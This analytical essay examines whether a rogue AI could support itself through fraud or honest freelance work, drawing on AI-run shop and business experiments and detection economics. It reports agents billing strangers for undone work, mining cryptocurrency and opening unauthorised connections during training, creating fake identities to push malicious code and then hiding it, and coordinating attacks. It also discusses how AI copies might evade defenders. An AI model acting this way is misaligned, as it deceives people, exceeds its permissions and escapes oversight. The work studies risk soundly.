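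The shop lost money, partly because its customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed manipulating Claude. They talked it into handing out discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would bear the request in mind. For a while, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up, a mistake much like that of the ransomware agent JadePuffer.

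The shop did better after Anthropic gave it newer models and better tools. Anthropic's December 2025 update, *Project Vend*, reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making Claude follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI agent, acting as its manager, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused.

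Claude remained easy to deceive. One employee said, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the company had voted on a name for the manager, and Claude ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the new chief executive. The people overseeing the experiment had to take control back from Mihir. They had also kept Claude from paying for anything itself, so a person checked each purchase. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that when Wall Street Journal reporters took over as customers, they got the AI to give away its entire stock.

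An AI that supported itself through fraud would deal with people much less friendly than Anthropic's staff. It would buy accounts and money-laundering services from criminals, who would cheat it if they could, and a marketplace that holds the payment protects a buyer from only some kinds of cheating. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the model to be helpful. If so, a model trained differently might be harder to cheat, and current models may be too. But the evidence that AI can win people's trust does little to show whether it can keep the money it gets from them.

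### Real businesses in 2026

Later experiments gave agents more money and more freedom. In Stockholm, Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café and told it to make a profit, be friendly and work out the details itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona hired staff, arranged the electricity and got permits for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

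Some of the café's early losses were set-up costs, but it was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in. Andon Labs also gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. That shop was losing money in September.

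A rogue AI would be more likely to try an online business, which needs no premises. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which an agent received a working iPhone app, a bank account and the instruction to grow the business as much as possible. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents had 72 hours to "make as much money as possible". In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026), three of the latest models each came up with five businesses.

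| Experiment | What people supplied | Sales | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm café, first month or so | $21,000, and staff to serve customers | $5,700 | More than $16,000 of the budget spent |
| One agent, 24 hours | An app, $350, a computer, unlimited model use | $0 | $447 lost |
| Seven agents, 72 hours | $300 and a computer each | $0 | About $3,200 lost, mostly on running the models |
| Fifteen businesses, 77 hours | $1,000, a bank account and a debit card each | $826 | $2,742 lost, before the cost of running the models |

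*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales in the December test. It sold products such as funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but spent so much on advertising that it lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but lost the least, $89 per business, because it did very little. Rules against contacting strangers may have held all three models back, and three days is a short time to build a business. Andon Labs concluded that the models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

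The same kinds of model do much better in simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average of about $15,500. The Decoder describes a simulated start-up in which Claude Fable 5's best run turned $1 million into $47 million over 500 days, although 11 of the 14 models never finished above their starting capital. But simulations can be too easy. The researchers behind the start-up test complained that in Andon Labs' simulation, an AI playing the supplier may reward promises that a real supplier would ignore. Probably more important, a simulation comes with customers, whereas the agents in the December test had to find their own and made all their sales through paid advertisements.

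In the seven-agent trial, Qwen 3.8 tried something very close to fraud when it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once, so nobody knows whether anyone would have paid. Qu and colleagues had suggested that an agent told to maximise revenue might drift into crime without anyone intending it. The invoices are some of the first real evidence for this conjecture, though they come from a single agent in a single short run. Models also differ in how far they will go. In the December test, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered a made-up date of birth on a sign-up form, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false one.

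### Why honest earning matters

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI can do the work that freelancers are paid for. It gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When the index was introduced in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

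To see what this could mean for an AI's income, suppose that each project pays $200 and that the client pays only for work of professional standard. An AI that succeeded 41.3 per cent of the time could cover the $313,000 annual cost of a server by attempting

$$\frac{\$313{,}000}{0.413 \times \$200} \approx 3{,}800$$

projects a year, or about ten a day. At 21 per cent it would have to attempt about 20 a day, and at 2.5 per cent about 170. An open-weight model on a rented server would probably score lower than Fable 5.2, but the amount of work required no longer looks impossible.

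If an AI can earn enough this way to keep running, it doesn't need fraud. Honest income is also easier to keep and use, because clients don't report the payment to the police, banks have less reason to freeze it, and the AI doesn't have to sell its coins at a discount or trust a launderer. A satisfied client may come back, while a fraud victim rarely has any money left. Evidence that banks can stop impersonation fraud therefore wouldn't show that a rogue AI would run out of money, and worries about self-funding AI don't depend on proof that fraud would work.

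However, to earn money, an agent must also find a client, agree a price and collect the payment. The index doesn't test these steps because it supplies the projects. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest of these three scores, yet all five of its businesses in the December test lost money. Receiving payment also requires an account, as it does in fraud.

A rogue AI selling honest work would also face competition. A client who wants work that Fable 5.2 can do may pay Anthropic for it, and companies will sell the same ability more cheaply every year. The price of such work should fall towards the cost of running a model, which leaves a rogue AI little profit. Andon Labs evidently saw this problem, since its rules required each business to offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. Fraud avoids this problem because victims aren't comparing prices. A rogue AI might therefore earn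 money honestly at first and have more reason to commit fraud as honest work paid less.

### Cryptomining during a training run

The agents described so far had instructions to make money or steal it. A research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba found an agent mining cryptocurrency without any such instruction. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how they trained ROME, an open model that writes code and uses other software. The team used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

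In at least one case, an AI agent used the graphics processors of the team training it to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The team began investigating after Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected suspicious traffic from the training servers. They first suspected a break-in or a badly configured network, but their training records showed that the alerts coincided with particular runs in which the agent was using tools and executing code.

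None of the agent's tasks included or required mining. People had supplied the processors, the ability to run code and some network access. The report's section on the incident doesn't give the currency, the amount mined or the wallet's owner, so the agent may have gained nothing. If the agent had no access to the wallet, it raised its developers' computing costs without acquiring anything for itself.

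The team calls the agent's cryptocurrency mining an "instrumental side effect" of training, which fits Bostrom's idea that resources help with almost any goal. Alternatively, the agent may have seen many examples of people installing mining software and repeated the pattern. The published account doesn't include enough of the agent's reasoning to decide between these explanations. Mining also turns compute into money, whereas an AI trying to keep itself running would need to turn money into compute. Still, the incident differs importantly from older mining malware, which people wrote in order to mine.

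### Fake accounts in a cybersecurity test

The clearest case of unprompted deception comes from a test in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

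In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The method resembles the Arup call, in which several impostors supported the same story. The agent chose whom to deceive and how, whereas in Gressel and colleagues' experiment people had designed the AI's character and planned its week.

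AISI had told the agent only to solve the challenge, without suggesting that it deceive anyone or telling it to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution, but the agent behaved the same way in some runs without the mistake. AISI had supplied the computers and open internet access, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters, so people outside the test would not have had the model in this form.

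The agent gained very little. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The agent did have working accounts for a few days, and other agents in the test found and reused some of what it had left behind. An AI living by fraud would need such accounts, but this agent obtained them to finish its assigned task, and nothing suggests that it was trying to support itself or escape.

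It was unclear at first whether Mythos 5 understood it was dealing with real people, since it had been told to attack a simulated network. In October AISI reported that it had replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not make the model attack less often, although newer Claude models did attack less. The code stayed out of the project because a person reviewed it carefully and rejected it. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, and that a more capable agent might not be stopped in the same way.

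## Whether ordinary criminal competence would be enough

AI agents have mostly lost money when left to earn it, but many human criminals fail at first too. Some people therefore argue that an AI would only have to be as persuasive as an ordinary scammer to support itself through fraud, because it could run many copies of itself at once.

### The case for ordinary competence

The argument starts from how little skill many scammers need. Workers in scam compounds follow a playbook, and many were forced into the job. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studies how people on cybercrime forums use AI and describes an industry that has divided its work into steps, some of which poorly paid employees can do with ready-made tools and almost no technical skill. If such people can take money from strangers, fraud can't require superhuman persuasion.

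An AI as capable as an ordinary criminal would have several advantages. It needs no wages or sleep, and once trained it can be copied as easily as a file. It can also keep going with a success rate that would discourage a person.

Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes is an influential source for this reasoning, but he assumes more than ordinary competence. He imagines AI copies that might have the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as software engineers and quantitative traders. He also describes a smaller start, in which one AI hacks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a few human allies and starts making money. That is closer to what a small criminal group does, though an AI that can hack into servers is already more capable than a scam worker following a script.

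Qu and colleagues argued in April 2026 that self-funding AI is a near-term possibility because the necessary parts already exist and only need combining. One of their examples is an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate it would earn about $10,400 a year, which is more than twice the cost of the cheapest single chip discussed earlier but a thirtieth of the cost of the eight-chip server.

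Modest ability matters more if each success pays for further copies. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of $N$ agents that break into computers and start more agents there. In each period of length $\tau$, an agent's attempt succeeds with probability $q$, each success adds $\kappa$ agents on average, and the population loses a share $\mu$ of its members:

$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu)$$

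The population grows only if $q$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$. If each success adds two agents and the population loses a tenth of its members per period, more than 5 per cent of the agents' attempts must succeed for the population to grow.

Agents that work together may also succeed more often as their numbers grow. Suppose a group of ten succeeds in 3 per cent of its attempts and a group of 1,000 in 8 per cent. The small group dies out and the large one expands, even though its individual agents are no more capable. Crawley and Tanaka cite an incident at OpenAI as evidence that agents can cooperate in this way. Agents there created a message board inside the company's systems and used it to share security flaws and coordinate unauthorised attacks on outsiders.

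Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and don't use it to make precise predictions. The model describes hacking, but the same equation would apply to an AI that rented servers with stolen money. It assumes that $\kappa$ and $\mu$ stay constant as the population grows, which is doubtful for fraud.

### What ordinary criminals rely on

A scam worker can succeed with little skill because other people find the building, open the bank accounts and keep the police away. An AI that matched one worker would therefore match only part of a criminal organisation. Hughes and colleagues argue that logistical, administrative and entrepreneurial skills matter more than coding in large-scale cybercrime. They say routine jobs such as cashing out and dealing with customers keep many criminal businesses from growing.

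Some of the necessary knowledge is local and probably not written down, such as which bank branch asks few questions or which official takes bribes. Prosecutors allege that Prince Group paid officials for protection. An AI could send a bribe, but an official has good reason to suspect a trap when the money comes from a stranger nobody can vouch for. Criminals also learn from each other. An AI could join their forums, although Hughes and colleagues found members complaining about posts that chatbots had obviously written.

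Ordinary criminals can also survive long periods of failure. Many of the small AI-assisted schemes on the forums brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, and some members combined fraud with low-paid manual work. One member guessed that if 5,000 people copied a popular scheme involving an AI-generated "influencer", 4,995 would fail. That is only one guess about one scheme, but it suggests that people who call fraud easy are thinking of the unusual scammers who succeeded.

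A person whose scam fails can get a job and try again later, but an AI that can't pay for its server stops running unless other copies pay for it. Running many copies helps only if the few that succeed earn enough to cover the rest. If one copy in 1,000 succeeded and each ran for a month on a chip costing 50 cents an hour ($360), the successful copy would have to earn at least $360,000 to cover the cost of all 1,000.

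### Why most attacks earn little

Most internet users appear to get through a given year unharmed, even though many neglect basic precautions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that this is because a criminal who attacks large numbers of people has to make money on average. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally help a thief get into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

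Herley had made a related distinction in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Some attacks, such as spam, cost almost the same however many people they reach. Others take effort for each victim, so the attacker reaches far fewer people and has to find unusually valuable ones. Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, puts long conversations with scam victims in the second group.

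Finding the right victims is difficult when they are rare. Let $d$ be the share of people who would prove profitable, and $T$ the share of attempts that must succeed for the attacker to make money. The attacker then needs observable signs that are at least

$$\frac{T}{d}$$

times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is profitable and one attempt in 20 must succeed, the signs have to be 500 times as common. For comparison, Herley cites figures showing that a positive mammogram is about 14 times as common in women with breast cancer as in women without it.

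Language models weaken this part of the argument. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) notes that tailoring an attack to each victim used to take a lot of manual effort. In Heiding, Lermen and colleagues' 2024 experiment, researching a person and writing to them cost about four cents, so doing this for a million people would cost $40,000. At that price, the dogs' names might be worth finding. If attempts became so cheap that one success in 1,000 was enough, the signs in Herley's example would need to be only ten times as common among profitable victims as among other people.

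The argument that collecting the money is the hard part still holds. Herley reports that stolen bank logins sold for a fraction of a penny per dollar in the account, and that a money mule could be used only once or twice before banks began reversing the payments. A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes the same imbalance, in which criminals can cheaply get more accounts and traffic to start attacks, but ways of cashing out are scarce and slow to expand. Extra copies of an AI mostly add to the supply of attacks, which was already plentiful.

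These older figures shouldn't be applied to every modern fraud. Herley cites an estimate that all spammers together earned tens of millions of dollars a year, while Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025. Many of those scams depend on large organisations, so the losses show that fraud can be very profitable, but not that an ordinary individual can profit from it.

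The theory also lacks enough evidence about individual success rates. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counted the kinds of email that scammers sent, not how many victims each kind persuaded. Beginners may copy the Nigerian story because it is easy and familiar, and mostly earn nothing from it. If so, an AI that only matched a typical scammer would probably run out of money.

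### When every copy fails together

Copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to write similar messages and make the same mistakes. Hughes and colleagues explain that defenders already detect large-scale cybercrime by looking for patterns in reused text and websites. A bank or platform that recognises one copy's methods may therefore be able to block the other copies too.

Suppose defenders have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding a weakness that every copy shares. The chance that they find it within a year is

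$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

That is the chance of losing the whole population, whether it has ten copies or 10,000. If the AI instead ran ten groups with completely independent weaknesses, the chance of losing all ten within the year would be $0.46^{10}$, or about one in 2,400. Copying alone doesn't provide this protection, because it doesn't make the groups different from each other.

An AI could create some of these differences deliberately by giving each group its own writing style, accounts and servers. Hughes and colleagues expect AI-generated text to vary more than the templates criminals used before, which would make it harder to detect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies which evade detection or earn money more efficiently would replace less successful ones, so the population would evolve. But this requires that the copies already differ and that some survive, so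 it would work better against gradual losses than against a sudden sweep that caught every copy.

Groups that look different may share a launderer or a wallet. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* proposes using centralised cash-out for detection. If investigators traced several groups to one wallet, they could connect frauds that had nothing else in common.

An AI also has to protect the hardware it runs on. If police seize a human scammer's laptop, the scammer still remembers how to run the scam. If they seize an AI's server, they may get its model files, its records and the keys to its money. They could also run the captured model to learn what its messages look like. The AI could keep encrypted backups elsewhere, but a person or another running copy would have to start them.

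### What success by human teams shows

When people and AI commit a fraud together, their success is good evidence about the steps the AI completed without help, but little evidence about the other steps. It may even overstate the AI's ability at its own steps, because people choose which conversations to give it and correct its mistakes. Hughes and colleagues found that even small schemes, such as selling AI-written e-books, involved a lot of copying, editing and "humanising" by hand.

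Scam compounds have used trafficked workers partly because they were cheaper than automation, so the involvement of people in a scam does not prove that the AI needed them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason not to infer AI's real-world effects from its abilities. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people and organisations take time to change how they work, and adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. One objection is that this describes cautious institutions, while criminals have no safety regulator and may not care if their software harms someone.

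Yet criminals on the forums have been slow to hand their work to agents. Hughes and colleagues closely read about 3,200 discussions from November 2022 to December 2025, and one of them read more than 20,000 others. They found almost no discussion of agents running the logistics of cybercrime. In the first half of 2026, coding with Claude became common, but agents mostly did routine maintenance and operated bots. Members often announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

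Only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to a rogue AI, because it wouldn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt it. It would still face the practical problems these criminals encountered, including how to turn working software into income.

### What the absence of a known case shows

Nobody appears to have documented an AI carrying out every stage of fraud on its own, from finding a victim to paying for compute. This could be because AIs can't do it, or because few have been in a position to try. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) states that no true "free agents" exist yet, because all AI systems remain under human control and serve human purposes.

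How much the absence should count depends on two probabilities. Suppose AI is capable of this kind of fraud. Let $a$ be the chance that an AI would have done it by now, and $r$ the chance that somebody would have recognised and reported the case. If someone starts out thinking it equally likely that AI is and isn't capable, then after seeing no case they should put the chance that it is capable at

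$$\frac{1 - ar}{2 - ar}$$

If $a$ is 50 per cent and $r$ is 30 per cent, the chance falls only from 50 to 46 per cent. If both are 90 per cent, it falls to 16 per cent.

Both values are probably well below 90 per cent. Criminals with cheap labour have had little reason to build a fully automated fraud, and the models of a few years ago couldn't have run one. A victim would see only messages and a payment address, and investigators who failed to find a suspect would probably assume that a gang had got away. Alibaba's researchers and AISI could establish that their agents had mined cryptocurrency or created fake accounts because they had records of what the agents did. There might be no such records for an AI on a rented server.

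Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that criminals may keep useful discoveries to themselves, but argue that if AI were transforming cybercrime, a market for the new tools would normally appear on the forums. This is a reasonable argument about human criminals, although the study covers open forums, not closed groups. It applies less well to an AI acting alone, which would have no obvious reason to sell its methods.

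The absence is much stronger evidence that such frauds aren't common. Even if investigators recognised only one AI-run operation in 20, the chance that they would have recognised at least one in 100 is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

if each case is independent. A few operations might have gone unnoticed, but hundreds probably wouldn't have.

### Mistakes, hired help and scale

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether an AI could link the stages of fraud, which depends on how far its mistakes would set it back. Qu and colleagues name the build-up of small errors over long tasks as a central obstacle to self-funding AI. People who think ordinary competence is enough tend to emphasise early mistakes with minor consequences, such as sending a message that nobody answers, while sceptics emphasise later mistakes with serious ones, such as losing a bank account.

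They also disagree about how well an AI would recover from setbacks. It could change its approach far faster than a gang could, but Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that modifies itself may lose abilities it already had. A bad change could make a small setback permanent, especially if the agent had already applied the change to every copy of itself.

An AI could hire people to do some of what it can't, such as buying computers in a shop, registering a company or visiting a bank. They might not know that their employer was an AI, since plenty of freelancers never meet their clients. But each worker would be a possible witness, and an employer who can't appear in person may struggle to stop workers from stealing. Scam syndicates control people with guards and debts, while an AI's main options would be to withhold payment or threaten to expose them. The AI agents that ran shops for Anthropic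 and Andon Labs were easy to cheat, though later models may be harder to fool.

Someone can accept that a rogue AI of ordinary ability would be hard to eliminate and still doubt that it would become powerful. In Crawley and Tanaka's equation, this would happen if a larger population attracted more attention and lost a larger share of its copies. Suppose each period's successes add 20 per cent to the population, while losses start at 10 per cent and rise by one percentage point for every 100 copies. Growth then stops when

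$$0.10 + \frac{N}{10{,}000} = 0.20$$

which is at 1,000 copies. The population could survive indefinitely at that size without growing any further.

These numbers are invented, but Hughes and colleagues found signs that AI scams already make further scams less profitable. Romance scammers complained that people had become warier of automated messages, and that some potential victims were talking to chatbots instead. Some forum members concluded that conversation with a real person was becoming more valuable. More AI scammers would make people warier still.
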